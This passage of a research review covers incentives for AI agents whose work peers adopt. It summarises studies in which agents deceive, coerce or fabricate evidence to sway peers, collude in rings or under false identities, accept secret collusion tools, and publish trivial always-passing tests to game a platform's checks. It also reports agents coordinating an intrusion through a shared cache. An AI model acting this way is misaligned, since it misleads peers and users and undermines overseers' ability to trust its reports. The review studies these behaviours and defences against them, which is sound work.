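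In one of two settings where the agents were peers, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. An influencer instructed to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Influencers given other instructions got their preferred slot much more often, but with some of those instructions, negotiations often ended without a meeting.

| Instruction | Influencer got its preferred slot | No deal |
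|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Most of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise, which the influencer turned down. A contributor that presses too hard can therefore lose an adopter that would have accepted a more modest request. The coercion runs also had a lower limit on turns, which may have added to the failures.

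The second peer setting is closer to an adoption scheme. Two research agents worked on the same problem and shared a forum, a leaderboard and files. One agent, the influencer, had a hidden goal of steering its peer towards an unproductive line of research. The researchers tested only persuasion, which raised the share of runs in which the peer changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself. Several influencers, including GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, had little or no detectable effect.

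In three further settings, the target had to approve or reject the influencer's request under a written policy. Instructing the influencer to deceive raised approval by 31 points, compared with 19 for persuading and 6 for coercing. Part of each increase occurred because the influencer could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

Threats seem to be a poor tactic. When targets rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their assessment. The models varied widely in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 did so in nearly every coercion run in the approval settings, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 runs across all the settings where the researchers tested coercion.

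False claims are a more serious concern. The persuasion prompt prohibited the influencer from making things up, yet 57% of persuasion runs in the approval settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of runs without an instruction to influence. The comparison runs were shorter, which left less opportunity for false claims, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Giving the influencer a goal of winning agreement was enough to produce overclaiming before any training.

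### What moves a peer

The tactics a reward would reinforce depend on what sways the adopter. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates between three copies of the same model and varied which parts of a peer's message an agent saw. They measured the odds that the agent would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own earlier one. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the peer's answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and showing only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7.

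This favours contributors that explain themselves, even if the explanation is unsound, and the adopter may not examine it closely. When Qwen had to answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, before writing any reasoning of its own, it had already made 65% of its eventual changes of answer. The figure was 22% when it reconsidered its answer without seeing its peers' responses. The other two models showed the same pattern, so the reasoning an adopter writes after reading a contribution is often not a reliable check on it.

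Batra and colleagues also varied the description of the peer. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of adopting its answer.

| Model | Strong track record instead of a poor one | Professor instead of a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 |

Agents therefore seem likely to earn more reward by claiming reliability than by claiming rank. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) similarly found that models give more weight than people do to signs of credibility and less to emotional engagement. A displayed adoption count would be a sign of credibility, so a contributor that won its early adopters by pressure could use the count to win more.

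An agent's influence on a peer depends more on the peer than on the message. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), seven open models classified short texts, saw the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed, and then answered again. The influence score is the increase in the probability of the peer's answer, adjusted so that 1 means the listener always switches. It exceeded 0.5 for most pairs of models. Scores varied more with the listener (a standard deviation of 0.19) than with the speaker (0.10). Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to sway, even though it nearly always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly on its own. Small models often persuaded large ones from the same family. Because listeners differ so much, a contributor that can choose its audience may gain more by finding an easily swayed peer than by improving its argument.

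The results also depended on whether the listener could see its own earlier work. When Llama 3.3 70B tried to influence Qwen2.5 72B, the score was 0.13 if Qwen could see its earlier answer and explanation, and 0.76 if it could not. Removing both models' explanations but leaving their answers raised the score from 0.13 to 0.53. With the roles reversed, neither change made Llama easier to sway. Showing an adopter its own reasoning is easy and may protect some models, but a designer would have to test it on each one.

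### Influence that travels through a network

In a group, a peer that changes its mind can also pass the message on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed copies of a model in networks of 18 to 42 agents, where they could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds. One or two agents had instructions to argue for a position on a policy question. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers. They did not reward any agent for persuading others.

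A single persuader moved 69–83% of agents at least 0.1 towards its position in the four sparser networks, but only 22–52% in the densest one. When a second persuader argued the opposite case, average beliefs ended much closer to the position the model takes when there is no discussion. Opposition also made agents waver more between the two positions.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on repetition. With two persuaders, each additional message from either one was associated with a small shift towards its side, and about 50 messages with a total shift of between 0.16 and 0.32. With a single persuader, seeing more of its messages was associated with almost no change. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not assign messages at random.

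Agents with no instructions to persuade also spread influence by relaying messages. With two persuaders, relayed messages usually had much less effect than direct ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, relays of the opposing persuader's position had about as much effect as that persuader's own messages. An adoption reward that counted indirect adopters would therefore give contributors a reason to recruit peers to spread their work, but counting only direct adopters would leave out part of the contributors' influence.

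Agents also didn't usually say that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% expressed a softer position. A reward based on stated agreement would therefore leave out most of these shifts, and anyone monitoring only the text of messages would miss much of the pressure that caused them.

### What a reward for persuasion teaches

The closest test of the full argument is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on a reward for changing another model's belief and then counted manipulative tactics. The experiment had one sender and one receiver, so it does not show how a team would behave.

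The sender played a prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with a fixed list of evidence. The receiver played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability and μ₃ is its final one. This works like an adoption reward with a single adopter and a continuous measure of adoption. It doesn't depend on whether conviction was right or whether the prosecutor's claims were true.

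After 100 training steps, both senders reached an average shift of 0.86 with a juror that started at 0.1, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B before training. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. The senders also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror harder to change its mind, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Although they had trained only on trials, they also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

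Among 42 tactics, misrepresentation, insistence and false information had some of the strongest correlations with larger changes in belief, but logical argument also correlated with larger changes. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. This supports the third step of the argument.

Some of the false claims were probably unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the senders whether invented claims were true, later versions of each model accepted more of them as real evidence than earlier versions did. Asking a contributor to declare its false claims would therefore catch only some of them.

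Training models on the outputs an audience selected produced smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members chose between two versions, and the researchers trained each model on the version the majority preferred. The audience represented customers, voters and social media users, not peers working on a shared task.

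Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, but often from a low base. With one training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. With the other method, the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Audience choice can therefore reward dishonesty, but how much depends on the model and task.

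Models can also overclaim when doing so brings no benefit. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), untrained agents that submitted competing bids had deception rates above 84%. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive, but it did not improve agents' chances of winning in the single-round contests. Training on adoption would start with models that already overclaim and would reinforce the false claims that peers believed.

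### Rewarding persuasion towards the right answer

An outcome-weighted reward should prevent contributors from gaining by misleading their peers about the answer, but it does not stop them from using false evidence to support a correct answer. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in a version of the game *Among Us*, where crewmates discuss which player is an impostor and then vote to eject someone.

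The researchers rewarded each message for its effect on the crewmates' beliefs:

r = Σₖ pₖ(after) − Σₖ pₖ(before)

where pₖ is the probability that crewmate k gives to voting for the true impostor. If a message raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.5 for three crewmates and leaves the rest unchanged, the speaker earns 0.75. An invented sighting of the impostor earns just as much as a real one, provided the others believe it.

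The trained crewmates shared useful observations, but they often made up evidence to get enough votes against the real impostor. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how often this happened with and without the speaking reward, so the experiment does not show that the reward caused the false evidence. False evidence in a shared record could mislead agents that later reuse it for another task, even if the answer it first supported was right.

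The full training method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from training agents to identify the impostor from what they saw and heard, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

### Why a team needs persuasion

A ban on influence would also prevent agents from correcting one another. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured the benefits and dangers of persuasion by giving GPT-4o arguments for right or wrong answers to difficult exam questions. Without persuasion, it answered 55.9% correctly. After three turns of arguments for the right answer, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, which means it corrected 85% of its mistakes. After three turns of arguments for a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 27.3% because it gave up 51% of its correct answers.

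Persuasion towards the truth raises accuracy by 37.7 percentage points, and persuasion away from it lowers accuracy by 28.5. If a persuader is equally likely to be right on every question, listening to it therefore improves accuracy when it is right more than 28.5 / (37.7 + 28.5) = 43% of the time. GPT-4o is right more often than that by itself, so a peer of similar ability could help. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain much less from listening to each other.

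Batra and colleagues' debates between copies of the same model support this. Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. It also led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did.

These debates also show why a team might want to reward persuasion. When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, the agents settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. A lone agent with the right answer has to persuade both of its peers, and a reward for doing so could make it less likely to give in. Laustsen and colleagues found that reading a peer's answer improved accuracy mostly on detecting sarcasm, the hardest of their three tasks, and generally reduced it on the easiest. A bonus for persuasion may therefore be most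 useful on tasks where agents often need help.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewarded persuaders for changes in a simulated listener's beliefs during a conversation. The trained persuaders learned to identify the listener's position before trying to change it. A contributor could use this skill to address a peer's real misunderstanding or to find a weakness in the peer.

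### Making pressure unprofitable

Testing protects adopters only against claims that the test covers. When Smith and colleagues had agents review unsafe code, the influencer often made claims about how the code would run in practice without any way of knowing whether they were true. Reviewers repeated these claims as facts and approved the code. An adopter should treat claims it cannot check as unsupported, and the scheme should reward adoption only after the relevant checks.

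Penalising pressure directly also helps, but it limits gains in persuasion. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 manipulative tactics that appeared in a trial. After 200 training steps, the senders used 55–57% fewer of these tactics, but the juror's average shift in belief improved by only 26–27%. The penalty reduced coercive language more than false or misleading evidence. Training Qwen3-8B on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini before this improved both results, to 60% fewer manipulative tactics and a 49% larger shift.

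The same model acted as juror, identified the tactics for the penalty and judged the final results, so some of the improvement may come from tactics that the model did not detect. Without the penalty, instructions and honest examples reduced manipulation at first, but the effect faded as training on persuasion continued. Senders taught to recognise invented evidence did so with close to 100% accuracy, but they did not become much less manipulative.

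The remaining option is to train the adopter. It would learn to reject corrections if trained only to resist persuasion, and would become gullible if trained only to accept it. It needs examples of both good and bad advice, with a reward for reaching the right answer either way. The incentives that Park and colleagues gave agents for revising their own answers followed this principle, and mainly helped the agents keep correct answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) has a related aim and uses reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable.

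However, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that models will resist peer pressure. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) tested several ways of preparing models for quizzes with peers of varying reliability. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome gave the best overall performance, but it made models more susceptible to social influence than before training. If most peers in training are helpful, accepting their advice earns more reward than checking it, and models may keep accepting advice when a peer is misleading.

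Agents that are sceptical but can't check claims can also encourage contributors to lie more. In Wei and colleagues' trials, senders trained against a neutral juror used false information in 73% of cases, while those trained against a sceptical juror used it in nearly all cases.

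## Can agents collude by adopting one another's work?

Pressure is necessary only when a peer is unwilling to adopt a contribution. A contributor can avoid that trouble by finding peers that will adopt its work regardless of quality because they gain from doing so. This kind of collusion can take three forms:

- In reciprocal adoption, agents adopt one another's contributions to collect the bonuses.
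- With false identities, a single operator registers many agents and has them adopt one another's work. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.
- In favouritism, members of a subgroup prefer one another's work to better work by outsiders.

(Publishing items in bulk to collect credits, as on EvoMap, needs no accomplice and is a separate problem.)

Researchers have found strong signs of false identities on a live registry of agents, but those agents exchanged ratings and earned no bonus for adoption. In simulations, researchers have produced favouritism by instructing agents to collude. It is still only a prediction that agents would adopt one another's work to earn a bonus, but the prediction follows from simple arithmetic.

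### A ring of five agents

Suppose five agents agree to adopt one another's worthless contributions. Each adoption costs the adopter 0.02, for instance in tokens, and earns the contributor a bonus of 0.1. Every agent adopts four contributions, and four peers adopt its own, so it gains

4 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.32

If adoptions among affiliated agents count at one tenth, the bonus drops to 0.01 and each agent loses 0.04:

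4 × 0.01 − 4 × 0.02 = −0.04

With a bonus of b, an adoption cost of c and a discount factor of λ, each member of a ring of m agents gains (m − 1)(λb − c). A ring of any size therefore makes a loss when λ is below c/b, which is 0.2 in this example. If the adoption cost were only 0.005, the ring would profit even if the discount cut the bonus to one tenth.

The remedy also depends on knowing which agents are affiliated. If the designer recognises only a share q of the ring's adoptions, the average bonus is 0.01q + 0.1(1 − q), which exceeds the cost of 0.02 until q reaches 89%. Checking for pairs that adopt each other's work would not catch every ring. The five agents could avoid such pairs by forming a circle in which each adopts the work of the next two, and each would still gain 0.16.

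Rings of independent agents are vulnerable to defection, because a member that stops adopting saves 0.08 and still collects 0.4 until the others notice. The adoption log that the designer uses to award bonuses also helps the ring catch defectors. An operator that controls all the agents doesn't have this problem, and its total gain from n identities is 0.08n(n − 1), or 1.6 for five identities and 30.4 for twenty.

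When adoption rewards are weighted by outcomes, worthless contributions should receive no reward. However, a colluding adopter could make such a contribution look valuable by deliberately doing badly when the designer tests the adopter without it.

### False identities on a live registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and publishing ratings of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the account address, so an owner can rate their own agent from a new wallet.

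To look for such wallets, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | Median cost of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
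| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Common funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because one source can fund wallets for unrelated users. The records also don't show whether agents or the people running them opened the wallets. The incentive is still clear, because a single top rating would lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100, and on Base the median agent had received payments worth 259 times the cost of that rating.

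At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. An adoption count would be just as easy to inflate if identities were this easy to create and nobody checked for real use. Requiring proof of payment would help only a little, because an operator that pays itself loses just the transaction fee.

### Favouritism within a subgroup

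The organisers of AAAI-27, an AI conference, reported evidence during reviewing that reviewers were coordinating to be assigned one another's papers. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 140 language-model reviewers and 100 invented papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and a program assigned three reviewers to each paper. In some runs, the researchers told roughly 18 or 47 reviewers to form rings of two or three, bid for their partners' papers and review them favourably.

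Collusion more than doubled how often ring members were assigned their partners' papers to review. They scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The effect on the conference as a whole was modest. Because the agents were told to collude, the simulation measures how much damage favouritism can do, but not how often agents would choose it.

It also shows why favouritism is hard to detect. Ring members bid only for partners' papers that matched their expertise, as honest specialists would. Detectors that used all positive bids flagged shared expertise as collusion. Those that used only the strongest bids identified some colluders precisely but missed many others. Detecting collusion from an adoption log would be similarly hard, because agents that work on similar tasks have good reasons to use one another's work. Discounting all adoptions within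 such a group would also penalise honest specialists.

### Do agents choose to collude?

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept an unfair advantage when they were free to refuse. Twelve models were offered a secret tool in two games: *Liar's Bar*, a card game in which players bluff and the next player can challenge them, and a text version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. The tool was either a secret channel for exchanging messages with one partner or a secret hint that gave both partners advice on strategy. It became active only if the partner also agreed.

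The basic offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. The researchers then tried five other wordings. The table shows acceptance rates for four of the models, with the channel first and the hint second.

| Wording of the offer | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
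|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Neutral | 58%, 90% | 100%, 49% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Not attributed to the game's designer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 52%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Without the word "unfair" | 0%, 86% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| With ethical concerns | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 55% |
| With ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 33%, 35% |

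Raising ethical concerns was the most effective deterrent. It cut acceptance to 0–16% in all eight larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted 55–100% of offers. Adding a warning about penalties such as disqualification lowered the range for those three to 33–65%. But the warning was not reliable. Mixtral 8×7B refused every hint when the offer raised only ethical concerns and accepted 52% when it also mentioned penalties.

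Removing the instruction to maximise points also reduced some models' acceptance of the hint, from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 still accepted every offer of the channel, and none of the eight open-weight models changed its behaviour.

The effect of neutral wording is the most worrying result, because an operator that wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair. More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the explicitly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's original refusals are hard to interpret because it also refused similar tools available to every player. Still, an unwilling partner can prevent collusion. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Claude always declined, so only 3% led to an alliance.

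Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small models play with the tools. In *Liar's Bar*, the secret channel reduced how often partners challenged other players' claims from 97.6% to 30.7% and raised their scores from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. This resembles reciprocal adoption, since each partner accepts the other's claims without checking them. But the game had no adoption reward, and the researchers gave the models the means to collude.

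### Written rules and enforced ones

A warning in a prompt can stop agents from accepting a tool for collusion, but it may not stop them from colluding when they discover a profitable way to do so. The best-known evidence comes from simulated markets. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare a written rule with an enforced one. Two firms run by language models decided how much of two products to make in each round. They could not communicate, but they could reduce competition by each specialising in a different product.

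The researchers tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs in total for each set of rules. They compared each run with the outcome expected if the firms competed independently. They classed collusion as severe if a firm was more than 150% more specialised than in that benchmark, if a market was more than 80% more concentrated, or if both measures passed somewhat lower limits.

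| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% |

The written ban prevented severe collusion in only five more runs out of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

Under the enforced rules, a program monitored specialisation, concentration and signs that the firms were moving together. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and could eventually suspend a firm. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. The principle is that collusion doesn't pay if

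pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the ring of five, each agent gains 0.32 per round. If the designer has a 10% chance of catching the ring in any round, the penalty must cost each agent at least 3.2.

The drop to 5.6% is large, and average collusion fell in all six pairings. But the program monitored the same two statistics that defined severe collusion, so some firms may have learned to stay below its thresholds while colluding in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Each round, the firms also received a notice with their status and advice on recovering from a penalty, but the experiment did not test these notices without the fines.

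*A Society of Researchers* cites this result to argue for institutions that control what agents can do. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a system of about 10,000 research agents in which applicants for computing time cannot exchange messages with the agents that judge their proposals. This blocks the most direct way to collude, but agents may find others. The paper reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

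### Discounting citations from affiliated agents

Traxia, a proposed platform where AI agents publish research, applies the one-tenth discount to citations. Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, defines an agent's h-index as the largest number h such that at least h of its papers each have a weighted citation count of h or more. The count for paper k is

ĉₖ = Σⱼ wⱼ

where j runs over the papers that cite it. The weight wⱼ is 0.1 if the same agent wrote both papers or if both authors are registered to the same human researcher, and 1 otherwise. The platform recognises researchers by their ORCID, a standard identifier for authors.

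Suppose an operator wants to give an h-index of 10 to an agent that has published ten papers, none of them cited. Without the discount, ten more papers that each cite all of the first ten would be enough, but with it the operator needs 100. That is a serious obstacle if each paper has to pass a careful review, as Traxia intends, but a small one if agents can publish freely. The h-index also helps determine who can make the final decision on a paper, so a group that inflated its members' scores could use them to approve more of its own work.

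The discount depends on the registry recording affiliations correctly. An operator that registers agents under several researchers' names avoids the discount, and so does a ring of five agents belonging to different researchers. Traxia requires a researcher to vouch for the development history of any agent built on a proprietary model, and that researcher loses reputation if the history is false. Dogah acknowledges that the researcher and the operator could collude. The paper contains no experiments and no proof that the discount makes self-citation unprofitable.

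*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation that is accountable for it. A reputation system could then disregard endorsements that all trace back to one owner. This would deal with false identities, but not with collusion between agents that have different owners.

### A reward rule that limits the gain from false identities

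A designer can also make false identities less profitable without detecting them. *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2024) considers a sponsor that wants agents to do some work, such as labelling pictures, and to tell others about the task. Paying for every new recruit would encourage agents to invent recruits. The paper's rule instead bases rewards on completed work, and an agent cannot complete more work by splitting itself into several identities.

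The agents that the sponsor contacts form the first layer, the agents they invite form the second, and so on. Layer k shares out the budget Bₖ that earlier layers left. Agent i in that layer receives

wᵢ = (cᵢ / Cₖ)Bₖ

where cᵢ is its completed work, and Cₖ is all the work in layers 1 to k plus a constant that keeps some money back for later layers. Agents beyond the first layer then pass a share β of this amount to whoever invited them.

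In the paper's example, the budget is 100, the constant is 20, β is 0.2 and each of eight agents does 10 units of work. The three agents in the first layer each get (10/50) × 100 = 20, which leaves 40. The three in the second layer each start with (10/80) × 40 = 5. Agent 1 invited two of them and receives 1 from each, so it ends up with 22.

If agent 1 attributes half its work to a fake recruit, its own share falls to (5/45) × 100 = 11.1. The fake recruit brings in (5/80) × 44.4 = 2.8, and the two real recruits pass on 2.2. Agent 1's total is 16.1, which is 5.9 less than it would earn honestly, because work in a later layer earns a share of a smaller budget.

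The proofs assume, among other things, that the sponsor can measure each agent's work and that an agent's identities together can't do more work than the agent could do alone. An operator with more computing power can do more work, but the sponsor then receives that work in return for what it pays. Under these conditions, an agent gains nothing by adding fake identities beside itself in the same layer.

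An agent that spreads false identities over several layers may gain, but it earns less than 1/(1 − β) times its honest reward, or 1.25 times when β is 0.2. This bound also requires that no agent does too much of the work. When β is 0.2, each agent's work must be at most about 12% of the sum of the constant and everyone else's work in its own and earlier layers. Only the two agents in the last layer of the example meet this condition. Raising the constant from 20 to 65 would make all eight meet it, but would also increase the unspent share of the sponsor's budget from 20% to 45%. Setting β to 0 removes any gain from false identities, but it also removes the reward for inviting others.

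This rule rewards agents for recruiting others, but a similar principle could apply when others adopt their work. Each adopter could receive a fixed amount of credit to give out, with the amount proportional to its own verified work. An agent that split into twenty identities would then have no extra credit to give. Five real agents could still give all their credit to one another, and Zheng and colleagues leave collusion between real agents to future work.

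### Limiting the trust that a group can receive

Reputation systems can limit false identities in a similar way. In *AgentValve* (2026), each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a seller's reputation depends on how much trust can reach it through chains of agents. If honest agents extend a total of 5 units of trust to an operator's identities, adding a thousand more identities cannot raise that total.

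*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested related ratings on 157 days of real payment records, covering 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million between agents and service providers. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings that 813 buyers would see cost 20% of those buyers' combined spending. The researchers estimate that the ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

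Both systems assume that colluders find it hard to win trust from honest agents. This assumption is reasonable for new identities, but less so for a ring of established agents, which can earn trust through good work and then use it to promote one another's worthless contributions.

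## What has happened on platforms where agents reuse one another's work?

Experiments on these incentives usually involve a handful of agents for a few rounds. Live platforms show what happens when thousands of agents, run by many people, can publish work and reuse one another's. EvoMap, the most closely measured of these platforms, rewards agents both for publishing work and for having it reused.

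### How EvoMap pays its agents

Agents on EvoMap publish two main types of asset, Genes and Capsules. A Gene is a strategy template for a class of problems. It specifies when to use the strategy, what the agent must not do and which tests must pass. A Capsule applies a Gene to a particular case. For example, a Gene for timeout errors might include steps for inspecting certain function calls and then running the project's tests, and the matching Capsule would contain the patch that fixed one such error.

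An agent with a new task searches its own store first and then EvoMap's central Hub. If neither has a match, it works out a solution and can publish it. The Hub rejects near-duplicates and hides everything else until it scores at least 25 on a ranking called the GDI. EvoMap calls this step promotion. The official formula is

GDI = 0.35I + 0.30U + 0.20S + 0.15F

where I is an "intrinsic" score based mostly on what the publisher reports about the asset, U reflects how often other agents fetch and successfully reuse it, S reflects their votes, and F is a freshness score that falls while nobody uses it. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the Hub shows the total out of 100.

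Ye and colleagues list what agents can earn:

| Event | Credits |
|---|---|
| Registering a new agent | 200 |
| Reporting the result of running an asset | 10–30 |
| Promotion of an asset | 20 |
| A call, when another agent downloads the asset | 0–12 |
| Winning a bounty, a task posted with a reward | Set for each task |

Each call to an asset pays a reward for adoption, and the reward rises with the asset's GDI. About three quarters of promoted Capsules scored roughly 40 or less, which pays at most 2 credits per call, so a typical Capsule needed ten calls to match what it had already earned from promotion.

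### What agents published and what they used

The study covers 47 days in February and March 2026. In that time, 128,054 agents published 799,389 Genes and 792,481 Capsules. Agents never called 98% of these assets. They reused 97% of the Capsules they called, but a Capsule that failed many times and worked once would still count as reused, so this is not a success rate for individual downloads.

Several things probably kept use low. When the researchers collected the assets, 73% were less than 30 days old. Many were also very specific, with 59% resembling too few others to form a topic. The most-used topics concerned optimisation and refinement, while the largest unused ones contained content written for a particular task. Users also complained about the Hub, and one wrote that its servers were down for 20 hours a day.

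Specificity can't be the whole explanation, because agents called only 0.31% of the assets in an average topic. Most of these were early ones. Within topics, 92.8% of the called assets were older than 90% of the others. Called assets that belonged to a topic averaged 648 calls each, compared with 247 for those outside any topic. The ranking may have added to older assets' natural head start, since each successful reuse raises an asset's score.

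The Hub promoted 75% of assets, but a tenth of the agents held 82.1% of the promoted ones. Only 19% of agents ever had an asset called. On the platform's forum, one user described farming credits by running two AIs in parallel, where one claimed tasks and generated assets and the other reviewed and published them.

Agents resolved only 18% of bounties, and the credits were similarly concentrated, with the top tenth of agents collecting 74% of them. Winning assets had slightly higher GDI scores than the others (a median of 38.7 against 35.5), which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the score may track problem-solving ability. But the GDI is one of the criteria for choosing winners, so this gap would probably appear even if the score measured nothing useful.

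### Tests that cannot fail

A Gene is supposed to include commands that test whether its solutions work. Ye and colleagues looked for commands that always succeed, such as printing "ok" or checking that true equals true. They then ran the rest in an isolated environment without the Capsule, where a real test should fail because there is nothing to test.

Researchers found that 66.0% of Genes had no validation and another 18.2% had only trivial validation. At most, the remaining 15.8% had meaningful tests, because a badly written test can also fail when the Capsule is missing.

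Ye and colleagues conclude that agents learned to bypass the requirement. Some surely did, since a test that only checks whether true equals true must be deliberate. But a missing test is weaker evidence of cheating, because much of what agents published can't be checked with a short command. In either case, the Hub let publishers write their own tests and did not penalise them for omitting them.

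### How far false data moved the ranking

The ranking score was no better protected. Usage and votes officially make up half of it, but 99% of assets had a usage score below 0.1 and 99% had no votes, so an asset's rank depended mainly on its intrinsic score. That score is the average of six numbers. One is the publisher's reputation, and the publisher reports the other five: its confidence, its run of successful tests, the size of the code change, the number of conditions that trigger the asset, and the length of the summary.

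Some of these are very easy to improve. The score for the code change, for instance, is

max(0, 1 − FL/1000)

where F is the number of files changed and L is the number of lines. An agent that claims to have changed 5 lines in one file gets 0.995, and one that reports 300 lines in eight files gets 0. The Hub can't verify the claim, because agents don't have to upload their full version history.

To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues registered new agents and published Capsules with content from research paper abstracts. They varied only the self-reported data and published each version 30 times.

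| Self-reported data | Average GDI | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| Typical | 38.6 | 65.0 |
| Most favourable | 40.2 | 75.3 |
| Most favourable, but with a large code change | 36.0 | 51.8 |

Moving from typical to ideal data raised the score by only 1.6 points, or about ten percentiles. A more serious problem for the ranking is that, with typical data and no exaggeration, paper abstracts that fixed nothing outranked almost two thirds of promoted Capsules. Even with the least favourable data, they scored only about a point below the promotion threshold.

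Few publishers seem to have exploited the formula fully. Only 1.4% of promoted Capsules reported the ideal size of code change, and just six had ideal values throughout. So the experiment shows the score is easy to inflate, but not that inflation explains which assets agents used.

### Did the payment for publishing cause the flood?

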